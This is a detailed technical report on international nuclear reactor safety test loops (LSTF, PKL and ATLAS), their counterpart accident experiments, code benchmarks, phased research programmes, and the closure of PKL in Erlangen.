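The main difference was timing. The core began to overheat about five minutes earlier in LSTF than in PKL, and its rods heated up faster. Carlos and colleagues looked for the reason in the design of the two vessels. In LSTF, a barrier separates the space directly above the core from the space under the lid, whereas in PKL at that time water could pass freely between them. LSTF also produces more heat in some parts of its core than in others, while PKL heated all its rods evenly in this test.

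The team calculated both experiments with TRACE and then changed its PKL model in steps:

- With the path to the upper space closed, the rods heated up as early as in the LSTF calculation, and the highest rod temperature dropped sharply.
- With LSTF's uneven heating across the core added, the peak was lower and came later, but the heat-up began at the same time.
- With LSTF's uneven heating along the rods added too, the peak rose again, and the start of the heat-up still did not move.

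A run with the original vessel and LSTF's heating pattern did not make the heat-up start earlier either. In the code, then, the shape of the vessel explains the timing. However, nobody repeated the experiment with the path closed, and TRACE miscalculated where the water was in the vessel in both loops.

The direction of the break may also have played a part. Carlos and colleagues describe LSTF's break as pointing downwards, and Belaïd and colleagues describe PKL's as pointing upwards. Water collects along the bottom of a partly filled pipe, so a hole there drains water for longer, while a hole at the top soon releases mostly steam. PKL's break switched from releasing mostly water to releasing mostly steam after about three minutes. A downward break would empty the loop faster and uncover the core sooner, as happened in LSTF. Carlos and colleagues do not examine this explanation.

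### One code, two answers

Belaïd and colleagues, who worked at PSI in Switzerland, calculated the same PKL experiment with an earlier release of TRACE version 5. Both teams knew the measured result, and both reported good agreement. The details of their calculations nevertheless differ:

| | PSI | Valencia (Carlos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the core | One pipe with seven cells | Part of a three-dimensional vessel, seven levels high |
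| Steam generator tubes | One group | Three groups |
| Highest rod temperature | 83 degrees too low | Slightly too high |
| Start of accumulator injection | 7 seconds late | 82 seconds early |

One of the two papers gives the measured start of the low-pressure pumps as 1,866 seconds after the break, and the other gives 2,060. So part of the apparent error in a calculation can come from how an analyst reads the data.

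The Valencia team's results also changed from loop to loop. In its LSTF calculation, the rods started to heat up about four minutes late and did not get hot enough, whereas in its PKL calculation they started slightly early and got slightly too hot. Carlos and colleagues attribute part of the LSTF error to their version of TRACE, which let them correct the flow of water or a steam-water mixture through the break, but not the flow of pure steam. Other analysts had predicted water levels better with a modified version that could also correct the steam flow.

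For both loops, TRACE calculated lower rod temperatures than the experimenters measured at the higher core exit temperatures, where operators would act. This error matters for safety because an analyst who used the calculations to choose the threshold for opening the valves would underestimate how hot the core had already become.

### Intermediate breaks in three loops

PKL-3 included another counterpart to an LSTF test, a small cold-leg break with controlled cooling through the steam generators. *ROSA/LSTF Test and RELAP5 Analyses on PWR Cold Leg Small-Break LOCA* (Takeda and Ohtsu, 2017) analyses this case. The two loops behaved alike below 50 bar, and in both the core water level recovered after the loop seals cleared.

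Loop seal clearing recurs in almost every comparison. Water in the low bends ahead of the pumps blocks the path of steam from the core to the break. Pressure builds above the core and pushes its water level down. When the steam blows the water out of a bend, the pressure drops and the core refills. The timing depends on the depth of the bends and the height of the core relative to them, which vary between reactor designs.

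JAEA ran a 17 percent cold-leg break as Test 2 of ROSA-2, listed as IB-CL-03 in NRC (2019), and a 13 percent break in the same loop. KAERI repeated both of these intermediate-break tests in ATLAS. Its engineers compared the geometry of the two loops to set the test conditions, and scaled down JAEA's measurements to compare them directly with their own. They also repeated an LSTF test of a 1 percent cold-leg break.

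| ATLAS test | Accident | Highest rod temperature in ATLAS | Compared with LSTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4.1 | 17% break, one failure in the emergency injection | 641 °C | Lower in ATLAS |
| A5.2 | 13% break, full emergency injection | 589 °C | Higher in ATLAS; the loop seals cleared later |
| A5.1 | 1% break, cooling through the steam generators | No heat-up | Loop seals cleared earlier in ATLAS |

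The operators also lacked the auxiliary water supply to the steam generators in both intermediate-break tests. The pressures, the flow through the break and the order of events were similar in the two loops, but the rod temperatures, which matter most for safety, differed. ATLAS was cooler than LSTF in the larger break and hotter in the smaller, so an engineer can't simply allow for one loop running cooler than the other. The rods in ATLAS reached 641 °C in the larger break and 589 °C in the smaller, so the gap between LSTF's two results must have been more than 52 degrees. NEA hopes that the combined data will help to explain such "cliff-edge" effects, in which a modest change in conditions makes an accident much worse.

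These two ATLAS tests cannot show whether the size of the break or the loss of injection made the difference, because both changed at once. The PKL team changed them one at a time. Its first run of test i2.2 had a 13 percent break, with emergency injection available in two of the four loops. The second had a 17 percent break with the same injection, and the third had a 17 percent break with injection pumps working in only one loop. According to NEA (2024), the team chose these variations because calculations made after earlier experiments had disagreed with the measured rod temperatures.

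In an intermediate cold-leg break, water rushes out of the vessel through the downcomer while steam and water leave the top of the core through the steam generators. The flow stalls somewhere in between, and the rods there dry out first. When the loop seals clear, water covers this part of the core again, but the top may become uncovered. Pressure had only a minor influence on where the rods dried out, even though PKL ran far below LSTF's pressure, so PKL's pressure limit matters less than it seems, at least for this accident.

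Test i2.1 repeated an LSTF test of a 1 percent hot-leg break, and nitrogen hindered cooling in both loops. The gas spread differently among the four steam generators than in a similar PKL-3 test, and the outcome also differed. NEA concluded that the gas does serious harm only if the plant needs its steam generators for cooling and gas builds up in all the working ones at once. A loop with only two steam generators can reproduce fewer patterns of gas buildup.

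### The joint workshops

The members of ROSA-2 and PKL-2 met in Paris in 2012 to compare their calculations. The *Provisional Agenda* (2011) for a PKL-2 meeting shows that they had begun planning the workshop four months after the PKL counterpart test. One aim was to discuss how far operators can rely on core exit thermocouples. The participants also recommended more counterpart tests, and PKL-3 and the first ATLAS project had run three by 2016.

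PKL-3 and ATLAS members held the next workshop in Lucca, Italy, in April 2016, with 60 participants from 16 countries. It centred on three benchmarks, in which analysts had submitted blind predictions of the same test. Each exposed different weaknesses:

- **ATLAS test A5.1, the 1 percent break.** Fourteen participants used seven codes. Most predicted the general course of the accident well, but as a group they had trouble with loop seal clearing and the surge of water from the accumulators, and they usually calculated too little flow through the break.
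- **PKL test H2.2, a complete loss of power.** Ten organisations used seven codes or versions. The timing and size of the calculated heat-ups varied widely, and some analysts missed the second one entirely. The accident tended to run faster in the calculations than in PKL.
- **ROCOM test T2.3, cold water entering a still reactor vessel.** Two fluid-dynamics calculations and three with system codes were all 20 to 30 percent off, and all of them mixed the cold water too thoroughly.

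The ROCOM result shows that codes can agree with each other and still be wrong. The fluid-dynamics calculations took about a week of computing and the system codes took between seconds and ten hours, but both had the same error. The experimenters could rule out a faulty flow measurement because a separate check of the injected water matched it to within 0.5 percent.

Some of the scatter in the PKL benchmark came from input errors. Analysts had entered the wrong loop volumes or accumulator water levels, and many had not modelled the loop's heat losses correctly. The participants agreed that correcting the heat losses would not remove every discrepancy. They asked organisers to spend more time on the test descriptions, since input errors affect the whole calculation.

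More detailed models often helped, especially with natural circulation. Bel V, the Belgian safety organisation, found that water flowed backwards in about 10 percent of PKL's steam generator tubes even during steady circulation, and recommended modelling more groups of tubes. But one three-dimensional model, which an analyst had assembled artificially from simpler parts, produced an unrealistic flow pattern.

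Codes also tended to underestimate the delay between the rods heating up and the thermocouples responding, at the point when operators would have to act. Earlier work had concluded that this error does not endanger emergency procedures, and the participants asked later projects to confirm this.

After the blind phase, analysts could see the data and improve their models. Fifteen participants using eight codes eventually took part in the ATLAS benchmark. The organisers scored their calculations by splitting the difference between the calculated and measured curves into frequencies and adding up the errors. Almost all the final calculations earned the grade "good prediction".

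PKL-4 and ATLAS-2 members met in Barcelona in November 2018, with 55 participants from 11 countries. Their benchmark was the third run of i2.2, the 17 percent break with the least injection. NEA's *Summary and Conclusions of the Joint PKL-ATLAS Workshop on Analytical Activities* (2022) credits the codes with "a certain maturity" in blind prediction. But the participants wanted analysts to routinely state the uncertainty of their results, and asked for a clearer explanation of the frequency method's scores.

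By then the members had also decided to use an open test in ATLAS-2 to repeat an LSTF break at the top of the vessel, the type of accident simulated in Test 6-1. The draft programme for the next workshop, in Barcelona in November 2023 (NEA 2023), lists two talks comparing such breaks, one in LSTF and ATLAS and the other in LSTF and PKL. The benchmarks that year covered passive cooling systems, which work without pumps.

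### From small loops to a full-size plant

Agreement between two small loops does not prove that a reactor would behave the same way. The three loops range from 1/288 to 1/48 of their plants' volume, a factor of six, but the plant is still 48 times the volume of LSTF, the largest loop. LSTF's hot legs are 207 mm wide, while a plant's main pipes are about 700 mm. All the loops are narrow and lose heat, so they could agree because they share the same distortions. They also copy different reactors, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and design. NEA reported in 2018 that regulators and plant operators were still debating how to account for scale.

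Scaling researchers such as Mascari and colleagues reply that engineers predict a plant's behavior with a validated code, not directly from loop data. If one code reproduces the same accident in loops of several sizes, with the same settings each time, its formulas are less likely to depend on size. Counterpart tests are useful even when the loops give different results, if engineers can trace the difference to a known feature. KAERI traced the missing heat-up in the 1 percent break to ATLAS's shallower pipe bends and lower core, which come from the Korean plant's design rather than from shrinking it.

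A few results can also be compared with real plants. KAERI measured natural circulation in ATLAS at 5.4 and 2.3 percent power, and the results fell within the range measured in pressurised water reactors, although the loop is built at half height. This supports the scaling of steady circulation, but not of a core that is drying out, for which no full-size measurements exist.

The reply is weakest where a code needs different corrections in different loops. When the same team used TRACE to model the same accident in LSTF and PKL, the calculated temperatures were too low for LSTF and slightly too high for PKL, so an analyst has no obvious correction to apply to a plant calculation. A study published by the NRC nevertheless applied Test 3 to a model of a full-size reactor with three cooling loops, and described the work as "a first approach".

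The Lucca participants proposed a more systematic effort, in which a group of volunteers would apply scaling methods to all the counterpart data, up to the size of a plant. They suggested setting up the group inside PKL-4 or ATLAS-2 to avoid problems with confidential results. They noted that good measurements from real plants would help, but that not every member would be able to see them. Seven years later, the draft programme for Barcelona still set aside time for "scaling approaches, techniques, and/or difficulties".

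## ATLAS in Korea, 2014–2028

KAERI built ATLAS to study one reactor, the APR1400, which injects emergency water directly into the reactor vessel instead of through the cold legs. Much of the loop's early work dealt with this arrangement, as did the international exercise of 2009, which simulated a break through half the cross-section of one of the injection lines (NEA, 2021).

ATLAS was also useful to countries with other reactors. *Simulation studies on natural circulation phenomena during an SBO accident* (Lorduy-Alós, Gallardo and Verdú, 2018) notes that the loop's half height leaves room for a ring-shaped downcomer around the core. Cold and warm water can spread and mix there much as they would in a real vessel, unlike in PKL's two-pipe downcomer, and developers of three-dimensional codes need data on this mixing.

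In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, a tsunami flooded its emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted. Engineers call the loss of alternating current from both the grid and the diesel generators a station blackout. KAERI had already simulated one at ATLAS in test SBO-01, which *Analysis of a Station Blackout Scenario with an ATLAS Test* (2013) describes.

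In June 2013 more than 30 experts from 13 countries met in Lappeenranta, Finland, to discuss KAERI's proposal for an international project. They backed it unanimously, and KAERI revised the technical content in response to their comments. The project began in April 2014 with a budget of EUR 2.5 million. According to NEA's *Advanced Thermal-hydraulic Test Loop for Accident Simulation (ATLAS) Project*, the agency's report on its response to Fukushima lists ATLAS as one of three new joint projects that used existing facilities to study the accident's safety issues.

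### The first matrix: accidents with several failures

The members agreed on eight tests under five topics. Most combined failures that reactor design rules do not require a plant to withstand together. Regulators call such accidents design extension conditions.

| Test | Accident | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1.1 | Station blackout | Late water supply to one steam generator | The core overheated, then cooled |
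| A1.2 | Station blackout | Passive cooling of one steam generator | The core did not overheat |
| A2.1 | Blackout with leaking seals on two coolant pumps | The same passive cooling, started late | Effective until the water in the steam generator tubes ran too low |
| A2.2 | Blackout, then one broken steam generator tube | Late water supply to the undamaged steam generator | The core overheated, then cooled |
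| A3.1 | Loss of all normal and auxiliary water to the steam generators | Injection by two of four pumps, with a relief valve stuck half open | The core stayed covered |
| A4.1, A5.1, A5.2 | Breaks of 17%, 1% and 13% in the cold leg | As in earlier LSTF tests | Described above, with the other counterpart tests |

The passive cooling in A1.2 and A2.1 came from a Korean design that replaces the pumps for the auxiliary water supply. Steam rises from the steam generator into nearly horizontal tubes in a pool of water above it, condenses, and runs back down by gravity. According to the NEA, Korean industry intended to use the system in the APR+, a successor to the APR1400.

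Test A3.1 illustrates how events happen faster in ATLAS than in a full-size reactor. The members assumed that operators would wait 15 minutes after the relief valve first opened before holding it open to lower the pressure, so KAERI waited 637 seconds, which is 15 minutes divided by the square root of two.

### How a blackout unfolds

*Test Specification of A1-1 Test for OECD-ATLAS Project* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation KAERI used to prepare A1.1, in which the late water supply starts when the water in the core has fallen to 1.9 metres. For the test, KAERI replaced this criterion with a rod temperature of 450 °C. It also added thermocouples in the main pipes and at the ends of the steam generators to record how unevenly the two sides of the loop cooled.

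The members assumed that no injection pump worked and that the steam-driven auxiliary water pump, which most plants have for this situation, failed too. They also assumed that a mobile pump arrived late and fed only one of the two steam generators. The safety and relief valves still worked. KAERI set the decay heat 20 percent above a standard curve. *Experimental Results of A1.1 Test for OECD-ATLAS Project* (Kang, Bae and colleagues, 2015) explains that KAERI also added about 80 kW to the starting power to make up for heat lost through the walls.

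The table gives the measured times, the same times converted to the slower time scale of a plant, and the times that Lorduy-Alós and colleagues calculated with TRACE after the test. All times are counted from the start of the blackout.

| Event | ATLAS | Converted to plant time | TRACE, for ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety valves on the steam generators first open | 12 seconds | 17 seconds | 12 seconds |
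| Both steam generators are dry | 93 minutes | 2 h 12 min | 93 minutes |
| Relief valve on the primary side first opens | 107 minutes | 2 h 32 min | 95 minutes |
| Water in the vessel reaches boiling point | 131 minutes | 3 h 6 min | 132 minutes |
| Pressuriser is full of water | 138 minutes | 3 h 16 min | 129 minutes |
| Rods reach 450 °C and the late water starts | 185 minutes | 4 h 21 min | 184 minutes |

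For the first hour and a half, natural circulation carried the decay heat to the steam generators, and the water there boiled away through the safety valves. Once the steam generators were dry, the primary side could no longer get rid of its heat. Its water expanded into the pressuriser, and the pressure rose until the relief valve opened. The valve opened and closed repeatedly, and the circuit lost some water each time. Circulation stopped at about 138 minutes. The water level sank into the core, and the rods began to heat up.

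Supplying water late to just one steam generator quickly restored cooling to the core, even though the rods had already started to overheat. KAERI supplied the water in bursts of almost one kilogram a second and kept the steam generator between 25 and 40 percent full. Steam condensed in its cooled tubes, the core refilled, and the flow on that side of the loop recovered. The other side had no water supply, and only a little condensate trickled back along its hot leg.

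A plant's operators could not have matched this timing, however, because they have no thermometers on the fuel rods and would have to rely on the core exit thermocouples, which tests at LSTF and PKL had shown to be slow. KAERI used the same 450 °C rod temperature to start the operators' response in A2.2 and later in a small-break test of the second phase.

Heat losses raise a further doubt about the converted times. An hour or more into a blackout, decay heat has fallen to around 1 percent of full power, which for ATLAS is roughly 0.24 MW, including KAERI's extra 20 percent. The primary side loses about 100 kW under the starting conditions by KAERI's own formula, more than the 80 kW KAERI allowed for, so the walls may have carried off a third or more of the heat. When Lorduy-Alós and colleagues repeated their calculation with perfectly insulated walls, the rods heated up about 51 minutes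 earlier. A plant loses a smaller share of its heat, so it would have less time than the table suggests, although the extra 20 percent of decay heat in the test offsets part of the difference.

Heat losses have much less effect on the flow. The temperature rise across the core drives natural circulation and is proportional to the power *Q* divided by the flow *G*, while friction grows with *G*². Setting the two equal gives *G*³ ∝ *Q*, so the flow varies as the cube root of the power. Lorduy-Alós and colleagues found an exponent of 0.35 in their calculations, close to the theoretical 1/3, for powers from 60 to 120 percent of the test's. At that exponent, halving the power reduces the flow by about 22 percent. Natural circulation therefore continued as the decay heat declined, and stopped only when the circuit had lost too much water.

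TRACE predicted the rod heat-up to within a minute, but its calculated relief valve opening was 12 minutes too early and it miscalculated the total water lost through the valve, so some of its errors probably cancelled out. The calculated peak rod temperature matched the measured one largely because the late water injection was triggered at 450 °C in both. TRACE did worse after that, calculating too much water in the vessel at the end and failing to properly reproduce the restart of circulation. In the experiment, the steam generators' safety valves leaked, and the flow meters could be wrong by 15 percent when steam and water flowed together.

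### Phase 2: water without pumps, and breaks in smaller pipes

The second phase, from 2017 to 2020, had eight more tests, and its new topics were chosen partly because of results from the first.

Passive cooling had worked well in A1.2, but there were few experiments of this kind to check system codes against. Plants also have little operating experience with passive systems. The forces that drive these systems are weak, so small differences in design or temperature can make the flow oscillate or stall. Phase 1 had tested passive cooling of the steam generators. Phase 2 added tanks that, unlike ordinary accumulators, can feed the core while the pressure is still high. A pipe from the reactor's circuit to the top of each tank equalises the pressure, and the water then runs down into the vessel by gravity.

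Regulation was the other main reason. Members had been interested in intermediate breaks since ROSA-2. In 2016 France removed the largest pipe break from the accidents its plants must be designed for, which makes intermediate breaks more important in licensing. NEA expected such changes to affect regulation worldwide, and Korean rules largely follow those of the NRC.

| Test | Accident | Result |
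|---|---|---|
| B1.1 | 2-inch cold-leg break, no injection pumps, passive cooling of one steam generator | The rods reached 450 °C; the core cooled after operators opened a steam valve on the other steam generator |
| B2.1 | Station blackout with high-pressure tanks | The tanks cooled the core |
| B2.2 | 2-inch cold-leg break with a passive injection system | The tanks cooled the core until they were empty |
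| B3.1 | Break in the pipe to the pressuriser, equivalent to 10 inches in a plant | The core did not overheat, even with one accumulator missing |
| B3.2 | Break in an injection line, equivalent to 8.5 inches | The core overheated, then cooled |
| B4.1 | Broken steam pipe, then five broken tubes in the same steam generator | Normal safety systems cooled the plant |
| B4.2 | Loss of cooling during shutdown, with the pressuriser open | The top of the core dried out; pumps refilled it when the rods passed 500 °C |
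| B5.1 | 1% break at the top of the vessel | Counterpart to an LSTF test, and the phase's benchmark |

In the B3 tests, the smaller break was more dangerous. Steam from the core had to blow the water out of a loop seal and the upper downcomer before it could reach the broken injection line, and the rods heated up in the meantime.

The passive systems performed less well than the summaries suggest. NEA (2022), the summary report on this phase, concludes that passive systems supplying water to the core are "very effective". In B2.2, however, the high-pressure tanks delivered little water until automatic valves released pressure from the circuit. KAERI had set those valves to open at rod temperatures of 380 and 410 °C. When the tanks ran out, the rods heated up again and passed 450 °C, the limit at which KAERI ended the test. The complete design also draws water from a large tank inside the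 containment, but KAERI left that tank out to simplify the experiment. NEA's main findings attribute the recovery in B1.1 to the passive system, whereas its detailed account and Kang and colleagues also credit the operators' steam valve.

NEA's project page lists long-term cooling of a partly blocked core first among the phase 2 topics. Debris that the emergency pumps draw in after a break could cause such a blockage. The test matrix instead begins with B1.1, and none of its eight tests covered this topic. The public reports do not explain why.

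### Eleven blind predictions of the same break

For the phase 2 benchmark, 11 participants using eight codes predicted the results of test B5.1 without seeing the measurements. The Belgian engineering company Tractebel coordinated the exercise. The test simulated an accident in which a hole at the top of the reactor vessel drained the circuit and the automatic high-pressure injection failed. Operators started injection by hand when the core exit thermocouples read 350 °C, and later opened the steam generator valves.

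Most calculations described the general course of the accident correctly. NEA reports "quite a large spread" in the timing of events and a notable difference in the highest cladding temperature, but its summary does not give the range in degrees. Some participants modelled the vessel as a single vertical column and others in three dimensions.

In the open phase that followed, almost every participant corrected a code that had let the break release water for too long. They changed the settings so that the break switched to pure steam sooner, as it had in the loop. Most of them then calculated the amount of water left in the circuit and the timing of the peak temperature more accurately. JAEA had made the same mistake in its predictions for Test 6-1 at LSTF more than a decade earlier.

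### Phase 3: a containment for the loop

Until 2019, ATLAS modelled the reactor's cooling system but not the building around it. KAERI then built a vessel called CUBE, short for Containment Utility for Best-Estimate Evaluation, and connected it to the loop. CUBE's volume is scaled down by the same factor as the loop's. It has inner compartments shaped like those in the plant and a system at the top that can spray water into the steam.

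The containment is the last barrier against a release of radioactive material, and water or steam from a broken pipe raises the pressure and temperature inside it. Analysts have to calculate how much mass and energy leaves the circuit and how it affects the air, walls and equipment in the building. With the two vessels joined, one experiment can test both calculations.

*Program and Test Description of the Third Phase of OECD/NEA ATLAS International* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) sets out ten tests for 2021 to 2024, with a budget of EUR 4 million.

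| Test | Plan | Why the members added it |
|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | Broken steam pipe releasing into CUBE | To study the circuit and the containment together |
| C1.2 | 16.4% cold-leg break releasing into CUBE | The same, with full emergency injection |
| C2.1 | 2-inch holes at the top and bottom of the vessel at once, with passive injection | To include the long-term water supply missing from B2.2 |
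| C2.2 | 13% cold-leg break with passive injection | To test the passive system on a larger break |
| C2.3 | Broken steam pipe with passive cooling of a steam generator | To test that system in a new accident |
| C3.1 | Cooling the plant with one steam generator isolated | To find a cooling rate that does not stop the circulation |
| C4.1 | Blackout, then a 2-inch hot-leg break | To test when operators must act |
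| C4.2 | Loss of all cooling during shutdown | To see whether passive cooling works from low pressure |
| C5.1, C5.2 | Open | For members to decide |

C3.1 addressed the problem seen under subject G2 at PKL, where steady cooling stopped the flow through isolated steam generators. An isolated steam generator may stay hotter than the primary side, and cooling too quickly then makes the water in its tubes boil. Operators may then be unable to lower the pressure enough to start normal shutdown cooling.

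KAERI wrote in its slides for the same programme that it planned the tests by "reflecting interests of the project participants". Two places in the test plan were open, and Kang and colleagues proposed using them to repeat LSTF or PKL accidents at ATLAS's scale, or for anything else members wanted. The Spanish regulator, CSN, likewise describes an open test that the members would define by consultation in *Advanced Thermal-Hydraulic Test Loop for Accident Simulation (ATLAS)*. In the end, C5.2 became a containment experiment in CUBE alone, without an accident in the loop.

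*Thermal-Hydraulic Behavior in Containment as Influenced by Steam Injection Location*, by Lee, Bae and colleagues, describes tests in which KAERI blew steam into CUBE at a constant rate, first where a break near a coolant pump would release it and then at the position of the main steam pipe. Instruments recorded pressure, humidity, and the temperatures of the gas and walls. In both cases the gas formed layers of different temperature, but the pattern depended on where the steam entered. The compartments, whose walls absorb heat and condense steam, therefore helped more in one case than in the other.

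The layering matters because commonly used containment safety codes treat a large space as one well-mixed volume. Lee and colleagues found that such a code may err on the unsafe side, depending on how the layers form. If hot steam gathers in one part of the building, walls elsewhere condense less of it than the code assumes, and the real pressure could exceed the calculated one. The cracked-nozzle study at ATLAS had found a similar weakness in models of the space under the vessel lid. An earlier set of three steam-pipe breaks, reported in *Integral effect test for steam line break with coupling reactor coolant system*, also produced layers in CUBE.

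In C1.2, the intermediate-break test, emergency injection refilled the core. Bae, Kang and colleagues found in *Integral Effect Test on Intermediate Break Loss-of-coolant Accident* that the pressure in CUBE rose more slowly once the break began to release water along with steam, and that condensation on the inner walls cooled the gas.

### Phase 4 and the spray tests

The fourth phase runs from January 2025 to December 2028 and again has ten tests. Its five topics are almost the same as in phase 3: the link between circuit and containment, passive systems, natural circulation, design extension conditions and counterpart tests. The emphasis has moved further towards passive systems, now including those inside the containment, and NEA has presented the work as relevant to small modular reactors. NEA's *ATLAS Phase 4 project launches to tackle challenging thermal-hydraulic safety issues* reports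 that 42 people from 20 organisations in ten countries attended the first meeting in April 2025.

KAERI tested CUBE's sprays first. Water droplets falling from the top of a containment reduce the pressure by condensing steam. They also stir the gas, which may break up its layers. KAERI had finished two runs by October 2025, when the members met in Lyon. According to NEA, the sprays performed in unexpected ways, and members planned to study the results further with their codes. NEA did not report whether the sprays cooled the containment better or worse than expected, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the finding bears on operating plants.

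The Lyon meeting also approved the specifications for the next tests and chose which tests to use as benchmarks. This time the plan is for analysts to do both blind and open calculations and to quantify the uncertainty of their results, as participants in the 2018 workshop had wanted. According to NEA, the members met again in Brussels in April 2026 to review new test results and calculations for later tests, and the benchmarks were still to come.

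### Who joins, and what they get from it

The first phase attracted the most countries.

| Phase | Countries | Organisations | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 16 | 27 | Belgium, China, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, India, Italy, Japan, Korea, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States |
| ATLAS-2 | 11 | 18 | Czechia joined; Finland, Hungary, India, Italy, Russia and Sweden left |
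| ATLAS-3 | 10 | 19 | Japan left |
| ATLAS-4 | 10 | 20 | Canada joined and Czechia left |

NEA's project page lists 15 countries in the first phase because it omits Italy, whose company NINE ran the benchmark as its contribution. Five Russian organisations had taken part, including the reactor designer Gidropress, as had India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. NEA gives no reason for the departures. Russia and Hungary may have left partly because their VVER reactors have horizontal steam generators, which ATLAS does not reproduce.

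Regulators and the technical bodies that advise them have been the steadiest members. The United Arab Emirates takes part through its regulator, FANR, and has the most direct interest of any foreign country, because its Barakah plant consists of four APR1400s, the design ATLAS is modeled on. The Spanish regulator, CSN, funded the blackout study at the Polytechnic University of Valencia. An engineer at the NRC supplied a preliminary TRACE model of the loop, and the Management Board allowed the team to publish. The work trained Spanish analysts on the loop and gave the NRC an independent check of its own code. The NRC also published the cracked-nozzle study, which the Korean regulator's institute, KINS, compiled under an agreement on the use of such codes.

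Utilities such as France's EDF and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power need data for licensing, and intermediate breaks have become more important to EDF since France changed its rules. Laboratories can test the codes they develop, such as the German ATHLET and the French CATHARE, on accidents that their own facilities cannot reproduce. China has sent up to three organisations at a time, including a centre that develops nuclear software in the first phase.

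Designers benefit less evenly. Nine of the 26 tests planned in the first three phases used passive systems that KAERI had fitted to ATLAS. Korea's reactor designers and manufacturers, including Doosan since phase 3, are members, so they and other countries share the cost of testing systems intended for Korean plants. KAERI warns that the behaviour of a passive system depends heavily on its detailed design. A foreign vendor can check its code against the Korean data, but it would still have to test its own system.

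## The closing of PKL and the plan to merge the separate projects, 2020–2026

In October 2020, two months before ATLAS-2 ended, Framatome began the last international programme at PKL. According to NEA's *Experimental Thermal Hydraulics for Analysis, Research and Innovations in NUclear Safety (ETHARINUS)*, the project had 24 partners from 13 countries and a budget of EUR 4.9 million, slightly more than PKL-4. Its organisers planned the tests to complement those of ATLAS phase 3, and members of both projects met at the Barcelona workshop in November 2023.

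### PKL's last tests

ETHARINUS took up questions that PKL-4 and the ATLAS projects had left open. It covered five topics:

- how well passive systems remove heat from the reactor
- accidents more severe than those a plant must be designed for
- the flow of steam and water in intermediate breaks
- cooling of a partly blocked core, a topic listed for ATLAS-2 but missing from its tests
- ways to cool a plant down after several steam generator tubes have broken

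Most of the ETHARINUS experiments took place in PKL. LUT University used its PACTEL facility in Finland for a few more test series on small breaks.

The PKL team ran two tests in 2024. One measured how much pressure the water loses around the circuit. Codes need accurate figures because PKL-4 had shown that the circuit's resistance helps determine where the core overheats in an intermediate break. The other examined how stopping the reactor coolant pumps during a small break affects the highest cladding temperature. Running pumps can keep a mixture of steam and water moving through the core even when the circuit has lost much of its water. When they stop, the water settles and the top of the core may dry out. NEA has published the aims of these tests but not the measurements. Under the usual three-year rule, the data should become available to all member countries in the second half of 2027.

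For the project's benchmark, analysts calculated a station blackout in which a passive system had to remove the decay heat. They finished the open phase, in which they could see the measurements, in 2024. The results are not public either. *NEA Advanced Thermal-Hydraulic Experiment for Nuclear Analysis and Safety (NEA/ATHENA) Framework* (Adorni, Bajorek and colleagues, 2026), a strategic plan for future research, still listed the summary of the Barcelona workshop as forthcoming in July 2026, more than two and a half years after the workshop. The delay matters because passive systems remain difficult to simulate, as Adorni and colleagues note.

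NEA chose one of the tube-rupture tests as International Standard Problem 52, a comparison of codes like the one on the ATLAS injection-line break in 2009. A working group of NEA's safety committee runs the comparison separately from the project. According to NEA's *Towards a more integrated approach to safety research in thermal-hydraulic processes* (2024), PKL had already supplied Standard Problem 10, on refilling the core, in 1981. Standard Problem 33, in 1994, used a PACTEL experiment in which the operators removed water in steps to see how natural circulation changed.

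A rupture of several tubes is hard for a code to simulate. The operators have to lower the primary pressure enough to stop the leak and cool the plant through the undamaged steam generators, while the water in the other loops may stand still. The code has to calculate all of this at once, including leaks that change direction, as one did in PKL-4.

### Why PKL closed

PKL stood on Siemens's research site in Erlangen. Siemens kept the land when it gave up its reactor business, and Framatome has been a tenant there for more than 20 years.

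Siemens announced in 2014 that it would turn its land in the south of Erlangen into a new campus. The fullest public account of what this meant for PKL is a December 2020 article by union representatives at Framatome in *KernIG* (2020), a newsletter of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The representatives wrote that the leases on all the buildings Framatome used at the research site had been terminated early that year, with effect from the end of 2022, to make way for the campus. Negotiations over extensions were dragging on, and they expected that Framatome might be allowed to use PKL until mid-2024 and would then lose it.

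Union members and works councillors from Framatome and Siemens Energy, another tenant, also lodged a formal objection with the city. The petition site openPetition reproduces it in *Äußerungen im Rahmen des § 3 Abs. 1 BauGB, Beteiligung der Öffentlichkeit*. They said the "PKL tower" would be demolished around mid-2024 and warned that this would end the international test programmes. Framatome would also lose KOPRA, a facility for testing power-plant components. They asked the city to freeze part of the campus plan for at least 12 months so that the companies could look for other sites. Their petition ended in spring 2021 after almost a year.

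In March 2021 Framatome signed a long-term lease that allowed it to move some of its laboratories and test facilities into one part of the campus. Its press release did not mention PKL. A loop built to a plant's full height needs its own tower, so it would have been much harder to rehouse than a laboratory. Katarina Franković, a union representative, argued that the developers would make room for laboratories only if they could easily convert the space into offices later.

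The trade unionists were campaigning to save jobs, and neither NEA nor Framatome has confirmed their explanation in its public statements on the closure and the lease. But PKL did close, as they had predicted more than three years earlier. NEA dates the closure from April 2024, and Framatome dismantled the loop after the last ETHARINUS tests.

If the unions' account is right, the joint projects did not fail for lack of members or money. ETHARINUS had a larger budget than the phase before it, but the members paid for experiments and had no say over the building. The lease had already been terminated when the project began in October 2020. Germany had also stopped building nuclear plants, which probably weakened the case for spending public money on new premises for the loop.

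When PKL closed, researchers lost its four separate cooling loops, its equipment for measuring boron and a team with decades of experience. Adorni and colleagues suggest that LSTF may make up for part of the loss. But LSTF, like ATLAS, has only two cooling loops, too few to reproduce some of the accidents the team simulated in PKL. According to NEA, LUT University is now one of the few laboratories in Europe that can still do such research.

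### SYSTHER and the data from a dismantled loop

The next project, SYSTHER (short for system thermal-hydraulics), began without a working PKL. NEA's *Strengthening thermal-hydraulics research in nuclear safety* (2025) presents it as a response to the loss of facilities in Europe. NEA had expected the project to start early in 2025, but its Programme Review Group and Management Board first met on 15 and 16 October, with nearly 60 participants from 14 countries.

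Three hosts share the project: Framatome, LUT University and CEA, the French atomic energy commission. They offered five facilities and 26 tests.

| Host | Facilities | Tests proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Framatome | PKL | 15, all of them already run |
| LUT University | PWR PACTEL, a circuit like that of the EPR; PASI, a passive cooling system for a containment; MOTEL, a model of a small modular reactor | 5 |
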